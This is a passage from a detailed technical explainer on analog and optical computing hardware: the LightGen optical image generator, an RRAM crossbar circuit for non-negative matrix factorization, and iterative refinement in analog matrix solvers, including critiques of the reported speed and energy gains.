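Each neuron has one of eight heights, which encodes three bits, so two million neurons hold about six million bits, or 0.75 megabytes. Stable Diffusion, a widely used digital image generator, has hundreds of millions of weights, and users can change all of them in software. Comparing neuron counts with those of a digital network would not be fair either, because one diffractive layer links each point to many points on the next. The two million figure is mainly a measure of how finely LightGen can shape light.

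### Training without ground truth

A classifier learns from pictures with correct labels. For a generator asked to produce a new cat, there is no single correct picture. Chen's team developed a training method called BOGT, short for "Bayes-based algorithm for Optical Generative model Training". Its loss is

L = α l_KLD + β l_mse + γ l_op

The term l_KLD is the KL divergence, and l_mse is the pixel-by-pixel mean squared error between two images. The standard VAE loss has counterparts to both but does not include the third term, l_op. The factors α, β and γ weight the three terms.

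The method is Bayesian in that, for a picture X, it estimates the probability distribution Q(Z|X) of the latent variables Z and pulls it towards a chosen prior P(Z). A conventional optical network instead learns to map each input to one prescribed output.

A VAE trained "without ground truth" still needs a large collection of pictures. It can use each picture as its own target when it calculates the reconstruction error, so the method doesn't need labels or matching pairs of inputs and outputs.

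The researchers did all of this training on a computer, using a software model of how light diffracts through the layers and enters the fibres. They adjusted the simulated phase shifts until the pictures were good enough, then etched the final values into glass. LightGen can therefore speed up a trained generator, but the training still requires digital hardware.

The finished device also has to match the model. In one test, the researchers shifted a diffractive layer by up to half the width of a neuron, about 1.5 micrometres. They measured the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a picture with a target pixel by pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1,

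PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared error. The unit is the decibel, and higher values are better. Retraining the layers behind the shifted one raised the PSNR from 13.80 to 16.05 decibels, close to its level before the shift. These values correspond to typical errors of about 20% and 16% of the full brightness range.

Retraining helps only if the later layers can still change. ACCEL's users can load corrected electronic weights after assembly, but LightGen's weights are etched into the glass, so correcting them would require a new layer.

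### What the chip generated

| Task | Pictures | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating animals | 512 × 512, in colour | Real test pictures | Classification accuracy close to that for real pictures |
| Denoising | Cursive handwriting | – | Legible writing from very noisy input |
| Style transfer | Van Gogh, Malevich and mosaic styles | VGG-19, StyleGAN and StyleID | Comparable by eye and by numerical measures |
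| 3D furniture | 256 × 256 views of indoor scenes | NeRF | Comparable by eye and in PSNR |

For the animal pictures, the team used AFHQ, a collection of close-up animal faces. According to Lightelligence, the generated pictures varied in species, colour, expression and background and showed details such as fur texture and reflections in the eyes. When the researchers had a digital network classify the generated pictures, it was about as accurate as on real ones.

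That test shows that the animals were recognizable, but it does not measure variety. A generator that drew the same convincing cat every time would also pass. Shao and colleagues show how far measures of quality can diverge. They rated several digit generators by how often an optical recognizer identified the intended digit and by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is better when lower. The recognizer correctly identified only 43% of the digits from a generator with an FID of 22.91, but 74% of those from another with a worse FID of 25.18.

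LightGen starts from an input picture, so how much its output differs from that picture also matters. Shao and colleagues measured this for their digital network using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. The similarity was 0.908 when the network reconstructed a digit with access to the original, but 0.602 when it generated a new digit from the 16-bit code alone. Comparable figures for LightGen's animals would help show whether it is generating new pictures or reconstructing its inputs.

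The denoising test relies on the fibres to filter out noise. Random specks spread their light over many modes, but each fibre carries only one, so most of that light does not get through. The main strokes of the writing pass through because training has matched them to the fibres, and noise that resembles a pen stroke would too.

In the style-transfer test, LightGen redrew simple pictures, such as a sketch of an apple, in a different style. Lines stayed continuous when the team processed a drawing whole, but broke up when they processed the same kind of drawing in patches. This is good evidence that a large optical layer helps, since little else differed between the two versions.

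To generate images of furniture, the team trained the system on 2D views of 3D objects. The researchers could rotate a chair or alter a part such as its armrests by changing the light in a few fibres. The output is a picture of the object from a given angle, not a 3D model. Shanghai Jiao Tong University also reports that the system can generate high-definition video.

### What "comparable" means

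Lightelligence writes that LightGen performed comparably to Stable Diffusion, StyleGAN, NeRF and VGG-19 "in specific tasks". Chen's team trained separate optical networks for narrow tasks and compared their output with that of digital models, but did not run any of the four named models on the chip.

Stable Diffusion generates pictures of almost any subject from a written description. LightGen takes no text, and its animal generator is limited to animal faces. StyleID, one of the methods used for comparison in style transfer, runs on Stable Diffusion, so matching it in three styles is weak evidence that LightGen can match Stable Diffusion's wider abilities.

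VGG-19 is an image classifier, but style-transfer programs use its inner layers to measure how well a new picture combines the content of one image with the style of another. The VGG-19 result concerns style transfer, not LightGen's ability to classify images. StyleGAN, a family of generators best known for realistic faces, was also a baseline for style.

A neural radiance field (NeRF) usually learns a single scene from many photographs and then renders it from new angles. The comparison with LightGen covered views of furniture at 256 × 256 pixels. PSNR is a reasonable measure here because each angle has a correct view, but the result does not cover large outdoor scenes or fine detail at higher resolution.

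These limits also affect the claim that LightGen is 100 times faster and more efficient. A digital model that can draw almost anything does far more calculation than drawing only animal faces requires. A small digital VAE trained on the same pictures would be a closer comparison.

### Equipment outside the chip

LightGen needs a laser, an input device and a camera outside the chip. As in most of the ACCEL tests, the light comes from a 532-nanometre green laser, and a spatial light modulator (SLM) writes the input picture onto the beam. After the light passes through the encoder, fibres and generator, a scientific camera records the result as digital data.

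"All-optical" refers to the path between the modulator and the camera. The modulator must change its pattern before the next picture can enter, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University calls the input devices "relatively outdated".

LightGen uses a single green laser, and its camera records only how bright the light is. A computer presumably produces the colour pictures by combining separate brightness maps for red, green and blue.

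The modulator also provides most of the control. To show a chair from another angle, the operator changes the input pattern, which changes the light in the fibres but not the metasurfaces. Each artistic style needs its own generator, so Chen's team used one shared encoder with several generators and steered the light to the one they wanted. Adding another style would mean training a new generator on a computer and etching new glass.

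## Peking University's circuit for recommendation and image compression

ACCEL and LightGen apply weights that a digital computer computed beforehand, whereas the Peking University circuit does part of that computation itself. It stores one of the two smaller matrices of a non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) as conductances in a crossbar of RRAM cells, and produces the other as voltages once the currents settle.

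### Predicting a rating from two smaller tables

NMF starts from a table R with no negative entries. It looks for two smaller tables U and V, also without negative entries, such that

R ≈ UVᵀ

If R has m rows and n columns, then U has m rows, V has n rows, and both have k columns. The user chooses k, the number of latent features. The raised T means that V's rows become columns. Tsuyuzaki (2026), in *OnlineNMF.jl*, describes NMF as a widely used way to reduce data to a small number of non-negative components.

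Suppose three people have rated films from 1 to 5, and Chloe has not seen Film C:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe | 2 | 4 | ? |

With two features, the following numbers reproduce all eight known ratings:

- Viewers (the rows of U): Ana (1, 0), Ben (0, 1), Chloe (0.25, 0.75)
- Films (the rows of V): Film A (5, 1), Film B (1, 5), Film C (4, 2)

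The method calculates a rating by multiplying the viewer's first number by the film's first number, doing the same with the second numbers, and adding the results. For Chloe and Film B, this gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4, which matches the table. For Chloe and Film C, the predicted rating is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. The method uses only the ratings, though someone who knew the films might call the first feature "action" and the second "romance".

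Storing U and V instead of the full table saves more space as the table grows. MovieLens 100k, a standard research collection of 100,000 ratings, covers 943 viewers and 1,682 films. The full table has almost 1.6 million cells, whereas U and V with two features together hold 5,250 numbers.

Because negative entries are banned, each rating is a sum of contributions that cannot cancel one another, which often makes the features easier to interpret. The ban also suits the hardware, since a conductance cannot be negative. A crossbar can store a non-negative matrix directly in its cells but needs a workaround for a matrix with negative entries. Sun and Ielmini (2022) describe several such workarounds in *Tutorial*.

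Real ratings rarely fit a few features exactly, so the aim is to make the sum of the squared errors small. Borle, Nicholas and colleagues (2025) note in *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Using Non-Von Neumann Computers* that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case. They tried solving it on the Dirac-3, a commercial machine from Quantum Computing Inc. that searches for low-energy states. The Peking University circuit carries out the main step of a standard method that usually finds a good factorization but not always the best one, so it does not get around this difficulty either.

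### One cycle by hand

The method is alternating non-negative least squares. Finding U and V together is hard because the two unknowns are multiplied together. Finding either one is much easier when the other is fixed, so the method starts with a guess for U, solves for V, uses that V to solve for a new U, and repeats.

In a small example, the table has rows (4, 2) and (2, 0) and there is a single feature, so U and V have one column each, u and v. The starting value of u is (1, 1).

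1. Keep u and solve for v. For each column of the table, the best value is the sum of u times the entries, divided by the sum of the squares of u. The first column gives (1 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (1² + 1²) = 3, and the second gives (1 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 2 = 1. So v = (3, 1). The product has two identical rows of (3, 1), and the squared errors add up to 4.
2. Keep v and solve for u. The first row of the table gives (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (3² + 1²) = 1.4, and the second gives (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.6. The product now has the rows (4.2, 1.4) and (1.8, 0.6), and the squared errors add up to 0.8.

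A second cycle lowers the total to 0.686, which to three decimals is the lowest possible with one feature. Neither half of a cycle can increase the error, because the old value is always one of the options. With more features, the method can still get stuck at an answer that is not the best.

With several features, each half-cycle has to solve many small problems of the same form. If r is one column of the table, the method needs the list v that makes Uv as close as possible to r. Leaving aside the ban on negative values, the answer satisfies

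Uᵀ(Uv − r) = 0

The brackets contain the errors, one for each row. Multiplying by Uᵀ weights the errors by each feature and adds them up. If the sum for some feature were not zero, a small change in that feature's value would reduce the total error. In step 1 above, v = 3 leaves errors of −1 and +1 in the first column, which cancel.

In each cycle, a digital processor has to solve such a problem for every film and then for every viewer. The analog circuit solves these problems instead.

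### A circuit that settles at the least-squares answer

A crossbar with amplifier feedback can solve equations such as 3a + b = 7 and 2a + 4b = 8, but the standard design needs as many equations as unknowns. In nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), a film may have four ratings but only two features, and the two voltages that represent those features usually can't match all four ratings.

A generalized inverse, the counterpart of a matrix inverse for matrices that are not square, gives the best compromise. Sun Zhong of Peking University, who also worked on the October 2025 equation solver, has helped develop circuits for it. In a 2020 design from *One-step regression and classification with crosspoint resistive memory arrays*, two arrays hold the same matrix, and the output voltages give the line that best fits a set of data points. Sun, Mannocci and Cai (2024), in *Roadmap to Neuromorphic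 Computing with Emerging Technologies*, describe such circuits as having two sets of arrays and two sets of amplifiers. One set of amplifiers turns the errors into voltages for the second set of arrays, and the other adjusts the answer.

The NMF circuit uses a more compact version. It still stores two copies of U, but extra compensation conductances let the wires between the copies do the job of the first set of amplifiers:

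1. The amplifiers apply the voltages v to the columns of the first copy. Each row wire collects the current Σ_j U_ij v_j, and the circuit subtracts the data value r_i from it.
2. No amplifier holds the row wire at a fixed voltage, so the remaining current pushes its voltage up or down. The wire settles at an error voltage p_i.
3. The error voltages drive the second copy of U. Each of its columns collects the current Σ_i U_ij p_i, which is one entry of Uᵀ(Uv − r) apart from a constant factor.
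4. Each amplifier receives one of these currents. If the current is positive, the amplifier lowers its output, and if it is negative, the amplifier raises it. The circuit comes to rest when all the currents are zero.

The error voltage in step 2 is

p_i = (Σ_j U_ij v_j − r_i) / G_i

where G_i is the total conductance connected to row wire i. This is where the compensation comes in. Suppose the cells on one wire add up to 6 units over both copies, and those on another wire add up to 8. An error of 2.4 would produce 0.4 volts on the first wire and only 0.3 on the second, so the circuit would give the second viewer's ratings less weight. Adding a conductance of 2 between the first wire and ground makes both totals 8, and equal errors then produce equal voltages.

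The hand calculation shows how the feedback reaches the answer. With u = (1, 1) and the data (4, 2), an output of 0 leaves errors of −4 and −2, which add up to −6, so the amplifier raises its output. An output of 4 leaves errors of 0 and +2, so the amplifier lowers it. At 3, the errors are −1 and +1, which cancel, so the output stays there.

A matrix with four rows and two features needs two amplifiers in this arrangement and six in the older one, which also has an amplifier for each row.

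Having two copies also avoids some digital work. A simpler circuit could store the equation's product UᵀU in a single array, but a computer would first have to calculate it. For NMF, the computer would have to do a new calculation in every half-cycle, because U and V keep changing.

Sun's group had faced the same problem in compressed sensing, which rebuilds a signal from fewer measurements than usual. According to Peking University's *Pushing compressed sensing to real-time edge applications* (2023), earlier analog designs either needed a matrix product calculated in advance or converted signals between analog and digital at every iteration. The group instead built a module that multiplies by a matrix and then by its transpose in one step, and placed it in a feedback loop. Using an RRAM array on a circuit board, the group recovered colour pictures and magnetic resonance scans at a peak signal-to-noise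 ratio of 27 decibels, a typical error of about 4.5% of the brightness range.

Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, write that such feedback circuits find a solution in constant time, regardless of matrix size, and that the NMF circuit solves each subproblem in one step. "One step" means that the voltages settle once. A complete factorization still takes several cycles. In each cycle, the system has to read out the voltages, convert them to digital numbers and program the new table into the cells, which takes time and energy. The settling time also depends on the amplifiers and the stored values. Sun and Ielmini analyse how long such circuits take to settle and under what conditions they settle at all, since feedback can also make a circuit oscillate.

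### Negative values, extreme values and missing ratings

The feedback loop described so far would sometimes produce negative features. For example, if two viewers with the features (1, 1) and (0, 1) rate a film 1 and 2, the film values v = (−1, 2) fit both ratings exactly, but NMF does not allow the −1.

The Peking University team prevents this through the power supply. Amplifiers often run between a positive and a negative supply voltage, so their outputs can be negative. The NMF circuit uses single-supply amplifiers, which run between a positive voltage and ground, so their outputs cannot fall below zero.

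This is more accurate than solving the problem first and then replacing negative values with zero. Changing (−1, 2) to (0, 2) would predict a rating of 2 from the first viewer, who gave a 1, leaving a squared error of 1. The best non-negative answer, (0, 1.5), has a total squared error of 0.5. When the first amplifier stops at zero, the second is still part of the feedback loop, so its output falls from 2 to 1.5 to compensate for the missing −1. Each feature of the best answer is either positive, with a zero entry in Uᵀ(Uv − r), or zero, with a zero or positive entry there. An amplifier stuck at ground corresponds to the second case.

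Features can also come out far too large when there is little data. Suppose the only person who rated a film gave it a 5, and this person's value for the single feature is 0.1. The best fit for the film is then 5 / 0.1 = 50, and the predicted rating from a viewer with a feature of 1 would be 50 out of 5. Programmers usually prevent this with a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared size of v to the error. The equation becomes

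Uᵀ(Uv − r) + λv = 0

With λ = 0.09, the film's value falls from 50 to 0.1 × 5 / (0.1² + 0.09) = 5. The circuit applies the penalty through an extra conductance for each amplifier, connected from its output back to its input. This conductance adds a current proportional to the output, which is the term λv. A larger conductance gives a stronger penalty.

Most viewers have rated only a small fraction of all films, so a recommendation circuit has to leave missing ratings out of the calculation rather than count them as zero. If two viewers both have a feature of 1 and only one of them has rated a film, with a 4, the film's value should be 4, but counting the missing rating as zero would give 2. The circuit leaves out a missing rating by connecting its row wire to ground. This keeps the error voltage on that wire at zero whatever the outputs are, so the wire sends no current into the second copy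 and does not affect the answer.

### Compressing a picture on twenty cells

The team built small arrays, from 4 × 3 to 4 × 5 cells, on circuit boards and ran the experiments with an Arduino, an inexpensive microcontroller board. The array sizes match the layout of the compact circuit. With one feature, each of the two copies of U takes one column and the compensation conductances take a third. With two features, each copy takes two columns, for a total of five.

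The largest array therefore had 20 cells. This is hard to tell from the press coverage. Сизов, for example, reports that the researchers tested the chip on amounts of data comparable to the databases of Netflix and Yahoo. The widely quoted factors of 12 in speed and 200 in energy are for a modelled processor with 1,108 cores, not for the circuit boards.

Sun prefers to use analog circuits for matrices and digital circuits for logic, according to 人民网's *我科学家牵头提出“现代模拟计算”统一框架* (2026), a Chinese news report. He does not present such analog circuits as a replacement for digital computers. In the NMF experiments, the arrays likewise solved the least-squares problems while digital electronics managed the sequence of steps.

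For the image test, the researchers cut a picture into 3,750 patches and factorized each one. The factors took up half the storage of the original. The picture rebuilt from the circuit's factors had a PSNR of 32.88 decibels, compared with 34.27 for the same compression in full-precision software. These values correspond to typical errors of about 2.3% and 1.9% of the brightness range, so press descriptions of the quality as "comparable" are fair. The software's mean squared error was 73% of the circuit's, which means most of the loss came from the compression and not from the analog hardware.

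Patches of 4 × 4 pixels with a single feature would give exactly this saving, since 16 brightness values become four numbers for u and four for v. Every row of the reconstructed patch is the same pattern of brightness, scaled up or down. This works well for plain areas and for horizontal or vertical edges. A thin diagonal line is the worst case. If only the four pixels on the diagonal are bright, a single feature fails to capture three quarters of the squared brightness.

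A factor of two is modest compression, since JPEG, the usual format for photographs, often shrinks them about tenfold with little visible loss. The experiment is more useful as a test of the circuit, because it required thousands of separate factorizations and the results stayed close to software results throughout the picture.

### Recommending films

The second test used MovieLens 100k. The team used two latent features and three cycles, then compared the predictions with ratings the circuit had not used. The analog hardware's test error was 0.0800, about 0.1% higher than the 0.0799 for the same algorithm in software.

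The learned recommenders that the team used for comparison did better than both, because the small arrays forced the researchers to divide the table into small blocks. A recommender finds viewers with similar tastes, and in a block of four viewers, each has only three others to compare with. Only about 6% of the table's cells are filled, so a random block of four viewers and four films would contain about one rating on average. A program that factorizes the whole table can use about 106 ratings to work out the features of an average viewer.

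The match between 0.0800 and 0.0799 is good evidence that the circuit carries out its algorithm correctly, but it is not much evidence of how good the recommendations would be. To judge that, the team would need arrays with many more rows, or a way to combine the results from many small ones. Ulmann and colleagues point out that crossbar size is limited in practice, so large matrices have to be split up anyway.

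### Why large programming errors do little harm

In the Peking University team's simulations, the NMF algorithm tolerated programming errors as large as ±60%, meaning that an RRAM cell meant to hold 50 microsiemens could end up anywhere between 20 and 80. This tolerance matters because programming RRAM cells is imprecise and the circuit reprograms them in every half-cycle, so errors could build up.

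One reason is that every half-cycle goes back to the original data. In the hand calculation, the cells meant to hold u = (1, 1) might actually hold 0.4 and 1.6. The circuit then finds the v that best fits these wrong values, about (1.76, 0.29) instead of (3, 1). Next, it solves for a new u from this v and the original table. If that step is accurate, the squared errors add up to 1.84, compared with 0.8 without the fault. Solving for v again lowers the total to 0.72, close to the minimum of 0.686, so the fault adds about one half-cycle.

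This correction does not fix errors from the final programming step, because no step follows it. Suppose the digital record says v = (3, 1) but the cells hold 3.3 and 0.9, each off by 10%. The circuit finds the best u for the values in the cells, so the product of that u and the recorded v has a total error of 0.95 instead of 0.8. The added error comes only from the last round of programming and does not accumulate across rounds.

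Another reason is that NMF has many acceptable answers, since the user needs the product of U and V to be accurate and doesn't need particular values in either table. Doubling a feature in U and halving it in V leaves every predicted rating the same, and with several features there are often other combinations that do almost as well.

This makes a large difference when two features are similar. Suppose U has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the data are 2 and 2.1. The exact solution is v = (1, 1). If the cell meant to hold 1.1 holds 1.05, an error of less than 5%, the circuit settles at v = (0, 2), and both entries are off by 1. Yet when a computer multiplies the intended U by this v, it gets 2 and 2.2, so one prediction is exact and the other is off by only 0.1.

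Ulmann and colleagues call problems like this ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the conductances cause large errors in the solution. They are less common in NMF because the ridge penalty keeps the solution from taking extreme values, and because a factorization with one or two features has few similar features that could be confused. When an engineer needs v itself, for example to decode a radio signal, an answer of (0, 2) instead of (1, 1) is wrong, so the circuit has to be far more precise.

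## How analog matrix solvers reach digital precision

The factorization circuit tolerates badly programmed cells, but a radio receiver that solves a matrix equation to recover a message needs an accurate solution. Sun Zhong's group at Peking University gets one from imprecise cells by solving the equation several times, each time correcting the error left by the previous attempt. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports solutions accurate to 24 bits, or about one part in 17 million.

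### Why a single solution is imprecise

To solve the equation Ax = b, a crossbar with amplifier feedback stores the matrix A, receives the vector b as input and settles at the unknown vector x.

The first source of error is storage. Each RRAM cell in the October 2025 device has only eight reliable conductance levels, between 0.5 and 35 microsiemens, so it can hold three bits, or one digit from 0 to 7. On a scale from 0 to 1, an entry of 0.64 has to be stored as either 0.57 or 0.71.

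Imprecise programming, drift, wire resistance and cells stuck at one value add to this rounding error. Zuo's team estimates the resistance between neighbouring cells at 1.73 ohms, which adds up across a large array. The ideal formula also assumes amplifiers with unlimited gain, but real ones leave a small voltage on wires that should be at zero.

Solving an equation can magnify such errors, and the matrix's condition number κ, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, indicates by how much. Mannocci and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a solution loses up to log₁₀ κ decimal digits of precision. For the equations 3p + q = 7 and 2p + 4q = 8, κ is about 2.6, so the solution loses less than half a digit. For the ill-conditioned matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), κ is about 42 and the loss is up to 1.6 digits.

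In one Peking University experiment, the circuit's solutions for a matrix with a condition number (κ) of 7.7 were off by 18.6% on average, a precision of 2.4 bits. With κ = 1.6, the circuit reached four or five bits.

### Correcting the answer in rounds

The remedy, iterative refinement, dates from 1963, when the mathematician James Wilkinson proposed it for digital computers. It combines a rough solver with an accurate multiplication:

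1. The low-precision circuit solves Ax = b approximately.
2. A high-precision multiplication computes Ax, and digital electronics subtract it from b. The difference, r = b − Ax, is the residual.
3. The low-precision circuit takes r as its new input and solves Az = r for a correction z.
4. The electronics add z to x and return to step 2, until the residual is small enough.

The two equations above have the solution p = 2, q = 1. Suppose the cells meant to hold 3, 2 and 4 actually hold 3.3, 1.8 and 3.6, all off by a tenth. The rounds then go as follows:

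| Round | Circuit's output | Running answer (p, q) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.706, 1.369) | (1.706, 1.369) | (0.512, −0.889) |
| 2 | (0.271, −0.382) | (1.977, 0.987) | (0.081, 0.099) |
| 3 | (0.019, 0.018) | (1.997, 1.004) | (0.006, −0.011) |
| 4 | (0.003, −0.005) | (1.9997, 0.9998) | (0.001, 0.001) |

The circuit's accuracy does not improve from round to round. Its output is always off by 6% to 21% of the target value, but that value gets smaller each time, so the larger of the two errors falls from 0.37 to less than 0.0003.

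The multiplication in step 2 has to be accurate. If it used the same faulty cells, the residual after the first round would come out as zero, and the process would stop at the wrong answer. In simulations with 50 × 50 matrices, Mannocci and colleagues found that the accuracy of the residual limits the final precision, while the accuracy of the solver mainly affects how many rounds it takes.

Refinement can also fail. To solve 3p = 6 with a cell that holds 1 instead of 3, the circuit outputs 6, then corrections of −12 and 24, and the error doubles each round. According to Zuo and colleagues, refinement works only if the spectral radius of I − AA₀⁻¹ is below 1, where A₀ is the rough matrix in the circuit. The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which the error shrinks or grows each round, about 0.11 in the table's example and 2 in the failed one.

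Earlier hybrid systems computed the residual on a digital floating-point processor, and their crossbars needed many multiplications to produce each rough solution. The Peking University device produces the rough solution in one step with a feedback circuit and computes the residual with analog multiplication.

### Spreading one number over several cells

To multiply accurately, three-bit cells rely on bit-slicing, which stores each digit of a number in a separate cell. The number 1,234, for example, is 2322 in base 8, because 2 × 512 + 3 × 64 + 2 × 8 + 2 = 1,234. Four cells hold the digits 2, 3, 2 and 2. To multiply by 5, the cells produce 10, 15, 10 and 10, and digital electronics weight and add the results: 10 × 512 + 15 × 64 + 10 × 8 + 10 = 6,170.

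Each partial result is a whole number, so the converter can round away a small analog error, much as a digital circuit ignores small voltage disturbances. An error too large to round away does more harm than it would without slicing. For example, if the first cell's result came out as 11 instead of 10, the product would be off by 512. Mannocci and colleagues call this effect noise amplification.

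Slicing also takes more cells and more operations. A 24-bit number needs eight cells, and the multiplication chip accepts only one bit of each input number at a time. For a 4 × 4 matrix of 12-bit numbers, three rounds of refinement took 288 low-precision multiplications, and all 1,152 partial results were correct.

Splitting a matrix into parts works for multiplication, since (A₀ + A₁)x = A₀x + A₁x, but not for solving, because the inverse of a sum is not generally the sum of the inverses. For example, 1/(2 + 2) is 1/4, while 1/2 + 1/2 is 1. The feedback circuit therefore holds only the most significant digit of each entry, and refinement recovers the lost precision.

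### From 4 × 4 to 16 × 16

The device used two RRAM chips made on a commercial 40-nanometre production line. One chip had an 8 × 8 array, which the researchers wired to separate amplifiers and converters on a circuit board to make the rough solver. The other held about a million cells and did the sliced multiplications. A personal computer controlled both, and digital electronics did the additions and scaling.

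With a 4 × 4 matrix of 24-bit numbers, the system gained about three bits per round and reached 24-bit precision after nine rounds.

Larger matrices needed another method, because big analog arrays are hard to make. Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *BlockAMC*, cite limits on manufacturing and yield, along with device errors. Their method cuts a large matrix into blocks and works through them in the way a student eliminates one unknown at a time. In the small example:

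1. Ignore q in the first equation and solve 3p = 7, so p = 7/3.
2. Put this into the second equation, which leaves 8 − 2 × 7/3 = 10/3.
3. Solve for q. Its coefficient is no longer 4 but 4 − 2 × 1/3 = 10/3, so q = 1.
4. Put q back into the first equation, which leaves 7 − 1 = 6.
5. Solve 3p = 6, so p = 2.

For a large matrix, each coefficient becomes a block, and the small arrays do the multiplications and solve the equations. The adjusted coefficient in step 3 would require calculating and programming a new block. For the matrices it tested, Zuo's team reused an existing block instead. Doing the same in the example, with 4 in place of 10/3, would give q = 0.83 and p = 2.06, and refinement can remove the error.

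The researchers inverted a 16 × 16 matrix using 4 × 4 arrays by splitting it twice. They solved one equation for each of its 16 columns, and after ten rounds the relative errors were around 10⁻⁷. The paper compares this precision with FP32, the 32-bit floating-point format common in scientific computing. The comparison is fair for numbers of similar size, but FP32 also keeps relative precision for very small and very large numbers, which a 24-bit fixed-point format does not.

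### Recovering wireless signals

The team chose a practical test in which the matrices are fairly small. In massive MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output), a mobile base station uses many antennas to serve several phones at once. Each antenna receives a mixture of the phones' signals, y = Hs + noise, where s holds the transmitted signals and the matrix H describes the paths between phones and antennas. The base station can recover the signals with

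s = (HᴴH)⁻¹Hᴴy

where Hᴴ is the conjugate transpose of H. Inverting HᴴH, the Gram matrix, is the expensive part. Its entries are complex numbers, so four phones give a 4 × 4 complex matrix, which the solver treats as an 8 × 8 real one.

In the first test, four simulated phones sent a 100 × 100 black-and-white picture of the university's emblem to 16 antennas. They used 256-QAM, which encodes eight bits in each symbol as one of 256 combinations of amplitude and phase. Neighbouring combinations are close together, so a small error can turn one into another. Earlier analog solvers had handled only 16 combinations. After two rounds of refinement, the solver recovered the picture without error.

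A larger test had 128 antennas and eight phones, which meant solving a 16 × 16 system of real-valued equations. After three rounds, the analog solver matched the bit error rate of FP32 digital processing, which shows that it was precise enough for the task. The researchers simulated the channel and its noise with a mathematical model and did not test a working radio link.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

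Zuo and colleagues found that the rough solver settled in about 120 nanoseconds for a 4 × 4 matrix and that a single multiplication took about 60 nanoseconds. For the timing tests, they replaced the board's usual amplifiers, which have a gain–bandwidth product of 16 megahertz, with 500-megahertz ones. The precision and speed results therefore do not all come from the same hardware.

In theory, the settling time depends on the amplifiers and on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, not on its size. The digital work grows with the cube of the size, so the projected advantage increases with larger matrices. The researchers estimated throughput by counting the operations a digital processor would need and dividing by the analog solution time. They assumed 32 × 32 solver arrays, although the largest they had was 8 × 8. For a 128 × 128 matrix, the estimate builds up as follows:

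| Assumption | Gain in throughput | Gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Measured response times, with the matrix split into blocks | About 10 times | 3 to 5 times |
| One large array instead of blocks | Roughly another 10 times | Roughly another 10 times |
| Faster circuits, at 20 and 10 nanoseconds | Another 4 times | Another 4 times |

These rounded factors multiply to about 400 for throughput and 120 to 200 for energy. The paper's abstract gives potential gains of 1,000 for throughput and 100 for energy.

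The throughput figure also compares the solver with a single GPU core. Zuo's team divided the performance of Nvidia's H100 by its number of cores, reasoning that a GPU's throughput is proportional to its core count. An H100 has more than 14,000 cores, so even a thousandfold lead over one core would be less than a tenth of the whole GPU's theoretical peak. A GPU seldom gets near that peak on a few small matrices, and an analog processor could contain many solvers, but the paper did not compare complete processors. The per-core comparison does not affect the energy ratio.

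The estimate includes the solver, the multiplications and the converters. It does not list programming the matrix into the cells, which a base station would have to do whenever the phones moved enough to change H.

Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* presented the projections as results, reporting that the chip used about 100 times less energy and outperformed the H100 by as much as 1,000 times. Peking University's *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) treated the 1,000-times figure as a projection, but also reported that the device had already surpassed top GPUs on medium-sized equations. That claim holds only for an estimate comparing 32 × 32 arrays with a single core.

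Such arrays are harder to build for solving than for multiplication because the feedback wiring is fixed, the circuit amplifies noise as it settles, and every row and column must be active at once, which produces large currents. Zuo and colleagues consider arrays of 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 large enough to be useful and call for putting the solver and the multiplier on one chip.

### The AX100

Anatrix completed tape-out of its commercial chip, the AX100, in October 2026, sending the finished design to manufacture. In tests, the chip solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds while using about 80 milliwatts, according to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. That is at most about 8 nanojoules per solution.

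The newspaper reports a thousandfold gain in its headline but gives neither the size of the matrix nor the precision of the answer, and the speed means little without them. It says a digital chip needs about 500 million multiply-and-add steps and tens to more than a hundred microseconds to solve a 512 × 512 equation. Standard elimination needs only about 45 million such steps for one real-valued equation of that size. The ratio of 100 microseconds to 100 nanoseconds is 1,000, but the comparison is fair only if the AX100 solved equations that large.

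Anatrix's chief executive, Xiang Rui, told the newspaper that the AX100 needs no iteration. In the October 2025 experiments, a solution without refinement had two to five bits of precision. If the AX100 is similar, 100 nanoseconds is the time for one rough answer, and a precise answer would take several rounds plus the multiplications between them.

Anatrix describes the AX100 as the first fully integrated chip to solve matrix equations in one step. Academic researchers have also put a solver with two 64 × 64 arrays and its feedback amplifiers on a single chip, using static random-access memory (SRAM) instead of RRAM.

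The best-known test results concern the training of neural networks. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error. Second-order training also uses the curvature, through the update

θ_new = θ − ηH⁻¹∇J

where θ is the list of weights, η the step size, ∇J the slope and H the matrix of curvatures (not the wireless channel). Computing H⁻¹∇J means solving a matrix equation.

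Suppose the error is ½(100a² + b²) and both weights start at 1. The slope is 100 for a and 1 for b. With a step size of 0.01, ordinary training brings a to zero in one step but shrinks b by only 1% per step, so b takes about 460 steps to fall to 0.01. Dividing each slope by its curvature (100 for a and 1 for b) brings both weights to zero in one step.

Anatrix ran a second-order training method on an autoencoder with 2.93 million parameters and a transformer with 2.72 million. The resources needed to update the parameters fell by 92% and 56%, respectively. Science and Technology Daily attributes the reductions to the second-order method, and Global Times to "the method tested with the chip". Some of the gain may therefore come from the method needing fewer steps, which would also help a GPU running it. Running second-order training on both processors would separate the method's effect from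 the chip's.

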